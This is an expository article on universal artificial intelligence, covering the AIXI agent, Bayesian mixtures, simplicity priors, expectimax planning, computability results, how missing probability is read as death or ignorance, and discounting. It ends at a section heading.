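# How universal agents choose actions, and why it is hard to say what makes them optimal

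## Agents, environments and histories

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of agents that must act in environments they know almost nothing about. An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives information in return. A universal agent is one that should do well in every environment of a very large class, usually all the environments that a computer could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter began the theory in 2000 by combining two older ones, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s and Richard Bellman's theory of sequential decisions from the 1950s. The best-known universal agent, Hutter's AIXI, is of theoretical interest because it needs more computation than any machine could supply.

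In their textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) call AIXI the "theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that Hutter supervised, Leike (2016) had argued that AIXI does not deserve that description, and some of the theorems that count against AIXI come from papers that Leike and Hutter wrote together. Both works treat AIXI as a precise object with provable properties. It remains open which property would make an agent optimal when it does not know which environment it is in.

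### The cycle of action and percept

The theory takes its setting from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. The agent and environment take turns. At time step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect reward. The environment determines what earns reward, so the same setup covers winning a game, solving a puzzle or steering a robot. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a reward signal because explaining a goal in words would presuppose an agent that understands language. Its example is a dog, which learns more from treats than from explanations.

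One example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, a player guesses whether tossing two 50-cent coins will give 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

Three definitions turn this cycle into mathematics, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, still start from them:

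- A **history** $h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$ is the full sequence of actions and percepts before step $t$.
- A **policy** $\pi$ assigns to each history a probability for every possible next action, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$.
- An **environment** $\nu$ assigns to each history and latest action a probability for every possible next percept, written $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$.

With fair coins, the environment of the Two Coins Game gives probability 1/4 to no heads, 1/2 to one head and 1/4 to two heads, whatever has happened before, and the reward follows from comparing that number with the guess. "Always guess 1" is a policy. So is "guess 1 for a hundred rounds, then guess whichever number has come up most often". A policy and an environment together fix how likely each history is. One multiplies the probabilities of all the actions and percepts in it:

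$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$$

In this model, the agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike notes that this separation works for a program playing chess or Go but often fails for agents in the real world, which are part of the environment and run on hardware within it. The theory mostly sets this complication aside.

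### Why the agent needs the whole history

Most work on reinforcement learning simplifies the problem by assuming that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. The latest observation is then a "state" that contains everything relevant to the next decision, so the agent can forget the rest. This assumption often fails in ordinary life. In Leike's example, a shopper in a supermarket cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember them. The general theory therefore drops the Markov assumption, so no summary shorter than the full history is guaranteed to keep everything relevant. It also drops the assumptions that there are only finitely many states and that the agent can recover from any mistake.

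In the Two Coins Game, a running count of the results would be as useful as the full record if the tosses are independent and the coins never change. An agent that does not yet know this needs the full record, because the number of heads might follow a seven-round cycle or depend on the player's previous guess, and a count would not reveal either pattern.

Since nobody hands the agent a state, it needs some other model of its situation. A Bayesian agent, one that represents uncertainty by probabilities, uses a set of weights. It begins with a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments and gives each a positive weight $w(\nu)$, its prior belief that $\nu$ is the true one. The weighted average of all the candidates is the mixture, written $\xi$:

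$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

The double bar means "given that the agent takes these actions", so $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ is the product of the probabilities that $\nu$ gives to the percepts, one after another. The mixture is itself an environment, and the agent can use it to predict and plan. After a history, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weights:

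$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}$$

An environment gains weight if it gave the percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave them a lower one. The probabilities of the agent's own actions do not appear in the formula because they would multiply the numerator and denominator equally and cancel. The agent therefore learns nothing about the world from its choice of action alone.

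Suppose an agent considers only two environments for the Two Coins Game. The coins are fair in one, and in the other each coin lands heads with probability 0.8, so two heads come up with probability 0.64. The agent starts with weight 0.9 on the fair environment and 0.1 on the biased one. It guesses 1, sees two heads and gets no reward. The probability of this percept under the mixture was 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.289, so the weight of the biased environment rises to 0.064/0.289, or about 0.22, and the weight of the fair one falls to about 0.78.

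If two heads come up again in the second and third rounds, the probability of the biased environment rises to 0.42 and then 0.65. After the second round, a guess of 1 is still slightly better, with an expected reward of 0.424 against 0.414 for a guess of 2. After the third, a guess of 2 is better, with an expected reward of 0.50 against 0.38.

Both hypotheses always keep some weight here, because each gives every possible outcome of a toss a nonzero probability. A deterministic environment, which predicts a single percept for each history and action, loses all its weight at its first wrong prediction.

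### All computable environments, weighted by simplicity

Bayes' rule only moves weight between environments that are already in the class $\mathcal{M}$. If the true environment is missing, experience cannot add it, so a universal agent needs a class large enough to almost always contain the true environment. Legg and Hutter considered admitting every possible probability rule but rejected the idea because there are uncountably many, some have no finite description, and most have little structure that an agent could learn. They instead chose the environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate.

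This definition allows random environments because it requires only that a program can calculate the probabilities. A very short program can do this for coin tosses, even though no program prints a typical sequence of them. Leike adds that quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable theories, and that no evidence suggests the physical universe is incomputable. The formal class for AIXI is slightly larger. It also contains environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, as if the percepts could stop.

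Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of prior weights to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, so every environment in the class gets some weight. William of Ockham preferred the simplest hypothesis, so simpler environments get more weight.

Simplicity here has an exact meaning, Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. An irregular string of the same length almost always has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. For an environment, $K(\nu)$ is in effect the length of the shortest program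 that describes its probabilities. The simplicity prior is then

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so that each additional bit of program halves the weight. The weights of the whole class add up to at most 1.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the intuition with a question from intelligence tests: which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10, which follows from the rule $2k$. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Since both rules fit the data, the only reason to favour 10 is a prior preference for the shorter rule.

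Evidence can overturn such a preference. Suppose the biased coins take ten more bits to describe than the fair ones, so the initial odds against them are 1,024 to 1. Each toss of two heads favours the biased coins by 0.64/0.25, or 2.56 to 1, so eight in a row are enough to make the biased coins the more probable explanation.

No program can calculate $K$ for every object, so a computer can only approximate the prior. $K$ also depends on which universal Turing machine one fixes. Changing the machine alters $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other, and Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But because $K$ appears in an exponent, even a 30-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a billion.

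### Value

To compare policies one needs a single number for how well each does. Simply adding up rewards fails, because over an endless future the sum can be infinite for good and mediocre policies alike. The usual remedy is a discount function, a list of non-negative weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ with a finite sum, one for the reward at each time step. Write $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \ldots$ for the discount weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

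$$V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}\left[\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+2} r_{t+2} + \ldots}{\Gamma_t} \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the average over all the futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ can produce together. Division by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With fair coins, "always guess 1" has value 1/2 and "always guess 2" has value 1/4. Here the discount function makes no difference, since the expected reward is the same in every round.

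The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by the current posterior:

$$V_\xi^\pi(h) = w(\nu_1 \mid h)\,V_{\nu_1}^\pi(h) + w(\nu_2 \mid h)\,V_{\nu_2}^\pi(h) + \ldots$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ are the environments in the class.

### What "optimal" could mean

If the agent knows the true environment, usually written $\mu$, "optimal" has a clear and undisputed meaning. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in $\mu$ after any history. With finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a discount function with a finite sum, an optimal policy always exists, though finding it can take an enormous amount of computation.

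When the environment is unknown, this definition no longer identifies an optimal policy. The best first guess is 1 with the fair coins and 2 with the biased ones, and the player has to guess before seeing any toss, so no policy is optimal in both environments. Even after three double heads, the agent with weight 0.65 on the biased coins expects a reward of 0.50 from its best guess for the next toss, while a player who knew which coins were in use could expect 0.59 on average.

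Judging an agent by its results in the true environment doesn't help much either. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but in this game the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent should take the actions most likely to succeed given what it has seen, even where these turn out badly. That seems right, but to say which actions are most likely to succeed, someone must first choose how to weight the possible environments.

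A criterion of optimality therefore has to rank policies across many environments and specify how much success in one makes up for failure in another. Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of a class, and he leaves this trade-off "vague on purpose".

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) regarded optimality as largely settled for pure prediction, because the predictions of a universal mixture converge rapidly to the true probabilities for any computable source. Acting is harder because a forecaster sees what happens next whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and one bad action can spoil everything that follows. Hutter had some optimality theorems for AIXI and a variant of it, but did not think them strong enough to remove all doubt. He wrote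 that the major problem was to find a "sufficiently strong but still satisfiable" notion of optimality.

Hutter's list opens with the question of what universal optimality means. A learning agent can approach, in several senses, the performance of an agent that knows the true environment. Hutter named candidates from statistics and control theory, including consistency, efficiency, asymptotic convergence and Pareto optimality (no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one). He thought some of these were stronger than necessary and others weaker than one would want. He suggested starting with restricted classes of environments, where performance guarantees are easier to prove.

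He also asked for relative results, meaning that if some policy has a desirable property in a class of environments, the Bayesian agent for that class should have it too. Failing a task that no policy can solve should not count against the agent. This requirement leaves open which properties are desirable, so it is weaker than it may sound.

Hutter called the first of his questions about optimality the most important, the least defined and probably the hardest of them. In his ranking of all 28 problems at the end of the article, it comes fourth for importance and twelfth for difficulty. He also mentioned an "easy way out", which is to call AIXI optimal by construction, since it maximises expected reward under its own mixture. Theorems that compare AIXI with an agent that knows the environment would then measure how much harder it is to act without that knowledge, rather than prove that AIXI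 is optimal.

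## AIXI: the action with the highest expected value under a mixture

AIXI plans like an agent that knows its environment, but it replaces the true environment $\mu$ with the mixture $\xi$. The derivation therefore starts with a known environment.

### Planning in a known environment

Suppose an agent knows that it is in environment $\nu$, has seen the history $h_{<t}$ and is considering action $a_t$. Each possible percept would bring a reward and lead to a longer history, from which the agent could go on to collect more. The value of the action is an average over the possible percepts, and it combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows:

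$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\frac{\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V_\nu^*(h_{1:t})}{\Gamma_t}$$

The star means that the agent chooses as well as possible at every later step. The value of a history is then the value of the best action available after it:

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) = \max_{a_t} V_\nu^*(h_{<t}a_t)$$

These are the Bellman equations. Each value depends on values one step later, so if there is a last step, the agent can work backwards from it. At the last step it picks the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier it knows the value of each possible last step, so it can pick the action with the highest expected total, and so on back to the present. If the interaction never ends, the agent can stop the calculation at a distant step $m$. Leike shows that this changes the value by at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$, the share of discount weight beyond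 $m$.

The literature calls an agent that plans like this in the true environment AIMU.

### Putting the mixture in its place

AIXI solves the same equations with $\xi$ in place of $\nu$:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}}(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a_t} V_\xi^*(h_{<t}a_t)$$

While "max" stands for the highest value, "arg max" stands for the action that has it. Kim and Lee define AIXI in the same single line. Replacing each value by its own Bellman equation gives the longer form:

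$$\arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\Big[\gamma_t r_t + \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \xi(e_{t+1} \mid h_{1:t}a_{t+1})\big[\gamma_{t+1} r_{t+1} + \max_{a_{t+2}} \cdots\big]\Big]$$

Maxima over actions alternate with averages over percepts. The maximum over $a_{t+1}$ is inside the average over $e_t$, so the agent can plan a different second action for each percept that might follow its first action. If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions and ignore whatever it saw along the way.

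For each percept it might receive, AIXI also calculates what it would then believe and how it would then act. The probability $\xi(e_{t+1} \mid h_{1:t}a_{t+1})$ uses the posterior weights that AIXI would have after seeing $e_t$.

This procedure is called expectimax. Leike describes it as the natural adaptation of minimax search, which programs use for games such as chess. Minimax assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, while expectimax averages over the possible replies. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of rounds. In the Two Coins Game, with three possible guesses and three possible results per round, a plan for ten rounds has to cover $9^{10}$ sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

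AIXI carries out only the first action of its plan. When the percept arrives, it updates its weights and recalculates. Unless several actions tie for the highest expected value, it then chooses the action that the old plan contained for that percept. Leike notes that this holds because the reward at step $k$ has the same discount weight $\gamma_k$, whatever the current step.

The mixture can be defined equivalently using programs. Each program $p$ has weight $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length in bits. The probability of the percepts so far, given the actions so far, is the total weight of all programs that would produce those percepts in response to those actions. These programs are deterministic, but Hutter points out that this doesn't exclude noisy environments, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

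### One policy for all environments

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the rule in its simplest form. The agent uses a table with a row for every policy and a column for every environment, where each cell holds the return that the policy would get in that environment. It multiplies each column by the probability of its environment, adds up each row, and chooses the policy with the highest total.

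The table works because a fixed policy's value in the mixture is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the environments. To derive this, take a policy $\pi$, a history $h$ and some possible future. The mixture's probability for the history and future together is $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu^\pi(h, \text{future})$. Dividing by its probability for the history gives

$$\xi^\pi(\text{future} \mid h) = \sum_\nu \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu^\pi(h)}{\xi^\pi(h)}\,\nu^\pi(\text{future} \mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu^\pi(\text{future} \mid h)$$

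because the fraction in the middle is the posterior weight from Bayes' rule. A value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities of this kind, so it splits up in the same way.

This holds for one policy at a time. The policy may respond to percepts, but it can't respond to the identity of the environment, which no one has told the agent. The highest value in the mixture is therefore usually lower than the average of the highest values in the environments:

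$$\max_\pi \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,V_\nu^\pi(h) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\max_\pi V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

The left side allows only one policy for all environments, while the right side allows a different policy for each, as if the agent were about to learn which environment it is in.

### A choice between safe and risky

To see how the rule handles uncertainty, suppose there are two possible environments, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.4. The agent has two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. "Risky" always gives 0 in A and 1 in B.

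With one step left, safe is better. It pays 0.5 for certain, while risky has an expected reward of 0.4.

With two steps left that count equally, the agent works backwards from the last step. If it plays safe first, it receives 0.5, and its weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4 because safe gives the same reward in both environments. Safe is then still the better choice at the second step, so the total is 1.0. If it plays risky first, it receives 1 with probability 0.4, which shows that the environment is B, and it plays risky again for a total of 2. With probability 0.6 it receives 0, which shows that the environment is A, and it switches to safe for a total of 0.5. The expected total from playing risky first is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so AIXI's rule picks risky.

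There are only six deterministic policies for two steps, so the whole table of policies and environments fits on the page:

| Policy | Total in A | Total in B | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then safe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe, then risky | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Risky, then safe | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Risky, then risky | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Risky; repeat it if it paid, otherwise safe | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
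| Risky; safe if it paid, otherwise repeat it | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

This policy wins because it does as well as possible in B and earns only 0.5 less in A than the best policy there, which plays safe twice and earns 1.0.

Two shortcuts give the wrong answer. The first is to act as if the most probable environment were the true one. Here that is A, where safe is the better action at both steps, so the agent would play safe and never find out about B.

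The other shortcut keeps both environments but averages the values of informed play. For each first action, it computes how much an agent that knew the environment could collect from then on. After safe, an informed agent would end up with 1.0 in A and 1.5 in B, an average of 1.2. After risky, it would end up with 0.5 in A and 2 in B, an average of 1.1. The shortcut therefore picks safe. The figure of 1.5 is wrong because it requires the agent to play risky at the second step if it is in B, and an agent that has only played safe cannot know that it is in B. The figure for risky is correct because playing risky reveals which environment the agent is in. As the inequality above implies, averaging over informed play overrates any action that leaves the agent ignorant of its environment.

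In the example, the agent gives up 0.1 of expected reward at the first step and gains 0.2 at the second. Information is more valuable when more steps remain. With $n$ equally weighted steps left, trying risky is worthwhile whenever the probability of B is above $1/(n+1)$. This threshold is one half for a single step, one third for two steps and one eleventh for ten. Discounting makes information less valuable. If the second of two steps counts less than half as much as the first, safe becomes the better first action again.

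AIXI thus explores without any special reward for doing so. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes actions that reduce the agent's uncertainty as "implicitly high-reward actions", because what the agent learns helps it get more reward later. Other methods add a separate rule for exploration. For the simplest learning problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, Leike mentions a rule that usually takes the action that has paid best so far but picks one at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. This rule keeps experimenting even when there is nothing left to learn, whereas AIXI experiments once and then stops in the safe and risky example.

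Leike warns against treating the Bayes-optimal policy as pure exploitation, which means only using what the agent already knows. The policy also explores, but only as much as the agent's beliefs make exploration seem worthwhile, which may not be enough to find the best policy. How much it explores depends on the prior, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a universal mixture under which doing nothing is almost the best policy.

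### When a best action exists

A policy with the highest expected value does not always exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions, 0 and 1, in which the agent's only reward is $1 - 1/t$, received at the step $t$ when it first takes action 1. Without discounting, waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing. Every policy is therefore worse than some other policy.

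The theory's usual assumptions rule out such cases. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many deterministic ways to act during the first $m$ steps, so one of them must be best for those steps. If rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, rewards after step $m$ contribute arbitrarily little to the value when $m is large enough. Together these assumptions guarantee that every environment in the class has a deterministic optimal policy. The mixture belongs to the class, so the guarantee covers AIXI. In the waiting example, discount weights that halve at every step make step 2 the best time to act.

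If two actions tie for the highest value in the mixture, the definition of AIXI allows either, and the agent may even choose between them at random. AIXI is therefore strictly a set of policies, which are equally good in the mixture but can differ in value in the true environment. For example, with one step left and equal weights on A and B, safe and risky both have value 0.5 in the mixture, but in A safe gives a reward of 0.5 and risky gives 0.

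### How closely a computer can approximate AIXI

When several actions tie for the highest expected value, the agent's expected reward is the same whichever one it chooses. Recognising a tie is much harder than breaking one, and this difficulty affects how well any computer can approximate AIXI.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, first prove that no program computes AIXI's policy, whichever universal Turing machine defines the prior. They assume that such a program exists and use it to build an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates.

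If a program could compute AIXI's policy, a program could also run this environment, so the environment would have some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI earns 0 at every step in this environment. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the rewards that its own policy brings, so AIXI's expected value falls towards 0. The environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below $w$. Departing from the policy would earn 1 forever if this environment is the true one, so a departure is worth at least $w$. Once AIXI's expected value drops below $w$, AIXI must depart from its own policy, which is impossible.

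An uncomputable ideal can still be useful if a program can approach it. A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if no one can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal agent should meet at least this standard, because otherwise it could not guide practical work. Hutter had described AIXI's actions as limit computable, but Leike and Hutter found that in general they are not.

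Ties are one reason. Suppose a program keeps improving its estimates of the values of two actions. If one action is better, the estimates eventually separate and the program settles on that action. If the values are equal, the estimates may keep overtaking each other, and the program may keep switching between the actions forever.

Leike and Hutter turn this difficulty into a proof by building an environment in which one action leads to reward 1 forever. The other action does equally well only if every search in an infinite list of computer searches eventually succeeds. If an agent breaks ties in favor of this second action, its choice reveals whether all the searches succeed, which no limit-computable method can determine in every case. This proof concerns the optimal policy for a specially built environment. The proofs that rule out limit computability for AIXI itself use an older definition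 of value and particular universal Turing machines.

The remedy is to accept a small loss of value. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is always within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible value. An agent that only needs an almost best action doesn't have to decide whether two values are exactly equal. Leike and Hutter prove that an $\varepsilon$-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable for every universal Turing machine. The permitted loss can shrink towards zero over time. However, a program may run for an enormous time before its answers are any good.

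Narrower classes of environments allow more practical methods. For slot machines with independent payoffs, John Gittins showed in 1979 that an agent can find the Bayes-optimal choice by computing one number for each machine and comparing the numbers. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues approximated the Bayes-optimal policy for a much richer class by replacing the full expectimax calculation with a search through randomly sampled futures.

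### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The computability results also depend on how the theory handles missing probability. Some programs in AIXI's class produce percepts for a while and then run forever without producing another. The class has to include these programs because no algorithm can identify all of them. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes.

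When such a program falls silent, its probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1, and so do those of the mixture. Mathematicians call a probability rule with this defect a semimeasure. The missing amount is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

If programs with 90% of the posterior weight produce another percept and the remaining 10% have stopped, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept add up to 0.9.

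Definitions of value differ on whether a reward counts if the interaction later breaks off. The Bellman equations above define what Leike and Hutter call the recursive value, which counts each reward when it arrives. Hutter's original definition for an infinite future, the iterative value, multiplies the total reward up to step $m$ by the probability that the history lasts until step $m$, then takes the limit as $m$ goes to infinity. As a result, it counts only rewards in histories that go on forever.

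Leike and Hutter show that an agent that maximises the iterative value can choose the wrong action. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. The first action gives more reward, but its iterative value is 0, so the agent takes the second.

The recursive value is also easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative, so extending the calculation by a step can only add to the total, and a program can approach the total from below. The iterative total can fall at any later step, because histories that contributed to it may end. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, use the recursive form throughout and call it arguably the correct one. Their upper bounds compare as follows:

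| Agent | Optimal policy | $\varepsilon$-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU, in a computable environment that never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with recursive value | $\Delta_3^0$ | Limit computable |
| AIXI with iterative value | $\Delta_4^0$ | $\Delta_3^0$ |

$\Delta_3^0$ is the class of problems that are limit computable for a machine with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Problems in $\Delta_4^0$ may require a still stronger oracle. In each row, accepting a small loss lowers the difficulty by one level, and using the recursive value instead of the iterative one lowers it by another.

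### Missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A policy chooses an action only after the previous percept has arrived, so if no percept comes, the agent never acts again. It seems natural to call this death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends this interpretation to policies, so that an agent whose action probabilities add up to less than 1 may cease to exist by failing to act.

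Martin and colleagues prove that dying in this sense has the same value as entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. This is because missing percepts add nothing to the sum, not because the agent's design assigns death a reward of 0.

Adding the same constant to every reward normally changes no decision, but here it can reverse one, because the reward for death stays at 0. Suppose staying alive gives a reward of 0.3 per step. An agent that knows this will avoid death. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive gives −0.7 per step, and the agent will prefer death. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain immediate death whenever an action would cause it.

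AIXI, which has to learn its environment, also becomes steadily more confident that it will survive. It receives percepts only while it is alive, so each one is evidence for hypotheses that gave survival a high probability. If one hypothesis gives a 10% chance of death at each step and another gives none, the odds of the first against the second fall about tenfold after 22 percepts, since $0.9^{22}$ is about 0.1. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual history goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. AIXI may still believe that actions it has not taken would kill it.

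### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the agent should be considered dead when a program stops producing output. They know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop when the agent is in real danger. A program may stop simply because it is a poor predictor. The question became pressing because they wanted to extend AIXI to maximise any suitable utility function over complete histories, not only rewards. If stopping means death, the designer has to assign a utility to every history that breaks off.

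They instead treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Suppose the mixture gives heads probability 0.5 and tails 0.3 on a coin toss, leaving 0.2 missing. The agent then considers every ordinary probability distribution that gives heads at least 0.5 and tails at least 0.3. Heads may have any probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and tails has the rest. A set of distributions like this is called a credal set.

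To get a single value from the set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the expected value to probabilities that do not add up. For a payoff $f$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\,db$$

For every level $b$, we take the probability that the payoff is at least $b$, then add up these probabilities over all levels. With ordinary probabilities, this gives the usual expected value.

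Suppose the payoff is 1 for heads and 0.25 for tails. The payoff is certain to be at least 0.25, which contributes 0.25. The mixture guarantees a probability of only 0.5 for heads, so the additional 0.75 from heads contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, for a total of 0.625. Assigning all of the missing 0.2 to tails, the worse outcome, gives the same total. In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected payoff in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it prepares for the worst distribution it cannot exclude. If the missing probability meant death with payoff 0, the toss would be worth 0.575. Normalisation instead rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which gives about 0.72.

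Wyeth and Hutter prove that for AIXI's usual rewards, ignorance and death lead to the same value. If the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0 and has no negative values, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value. The worst possible continuation of a history then gives a reward of 0 forever, as death does.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If silence means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If silence means ignorance, the agent assumes that even the worst continuation gives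 a reward of 1 at every step, since no lower reward exists. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better of the two policies.

The ignorance interpretation also removes the dependence on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the expected value by the same amount under every distribution in the credal set, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An agent with negative rewards no longer has a reason to seek silence, because it expects the worst reward to follow the silence.

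Another theorem shows that a program can approximate the optimal Choquet value from below if a program can do the same for the utility function and that function is continuous, which roughly means that the distant future makes little difference to it. This is a stronger property than limit computability. Under the death interpretation, approximation from below may be impossible if rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter add that the gain is smaller than it looks, since the limit-computable approximation of AIXI only needs the value to be limit computable.

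The Choquet integral also cannot express every utility function that the death interpretation allows. A designer who interprets the end of a history as death can assign that history any utility, even one higher than the utility of every possible continuation. The Choquet integral always assigns it the utility of the worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism, and they leave open whether some form of normalisation has a better philosophical justification.

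## An agent that postpones its reward: discounting and the horizon

Discounting keeps the sum of future rewards finite, and it also affects when an agent acts. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates this with a simple environment. At each step $k$, the agent can either take a reward of $k/(k+1)$ or wait and receive nothing for that step. The available rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and once the agent takes one, it receives no more.

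This is Wyeth and Hutter's waiting example shifted by one step. Their version had no best policy, because nothing limited how far ahead the agent looked. The agent here knows its environment and has a best plan at every step, but with the wrong kind of discounting it still never collects any reward.

### A window that moves with the agent

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the current step and the next one, and ignores everything later. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. The next reward is always larger, by

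$$\frac{k+1}{k+2} - \frac{k}{k+1} = \frac{1}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

and the agent waits forever. A longer window doesn't help. With a window of ten steps, the agent plans at step 1 to cash in at step 10, and at step 2 it plans to cash in at step 11. An agent that considers only the current step takes 1/2 immediately, which is more than any agent with a longer window ever gets.

The agent postpones its reward because the end of the window keeps moving. If it had a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and weighted them all equally, it would wait until step $m$ and collect $m/(m+1)$. But the designer would have to know $m$ in advance, and Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, points out that people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does.

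The designer can't avoid the problem by letting $m$ go to infinity either, because the agent then postpones collecting its reward forever. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy" and gives another example, in which $\sqrt{l}$ days of work in a row earn $l$ days of holiday. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. An agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more, so it never takes one.

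### Geometric discounting

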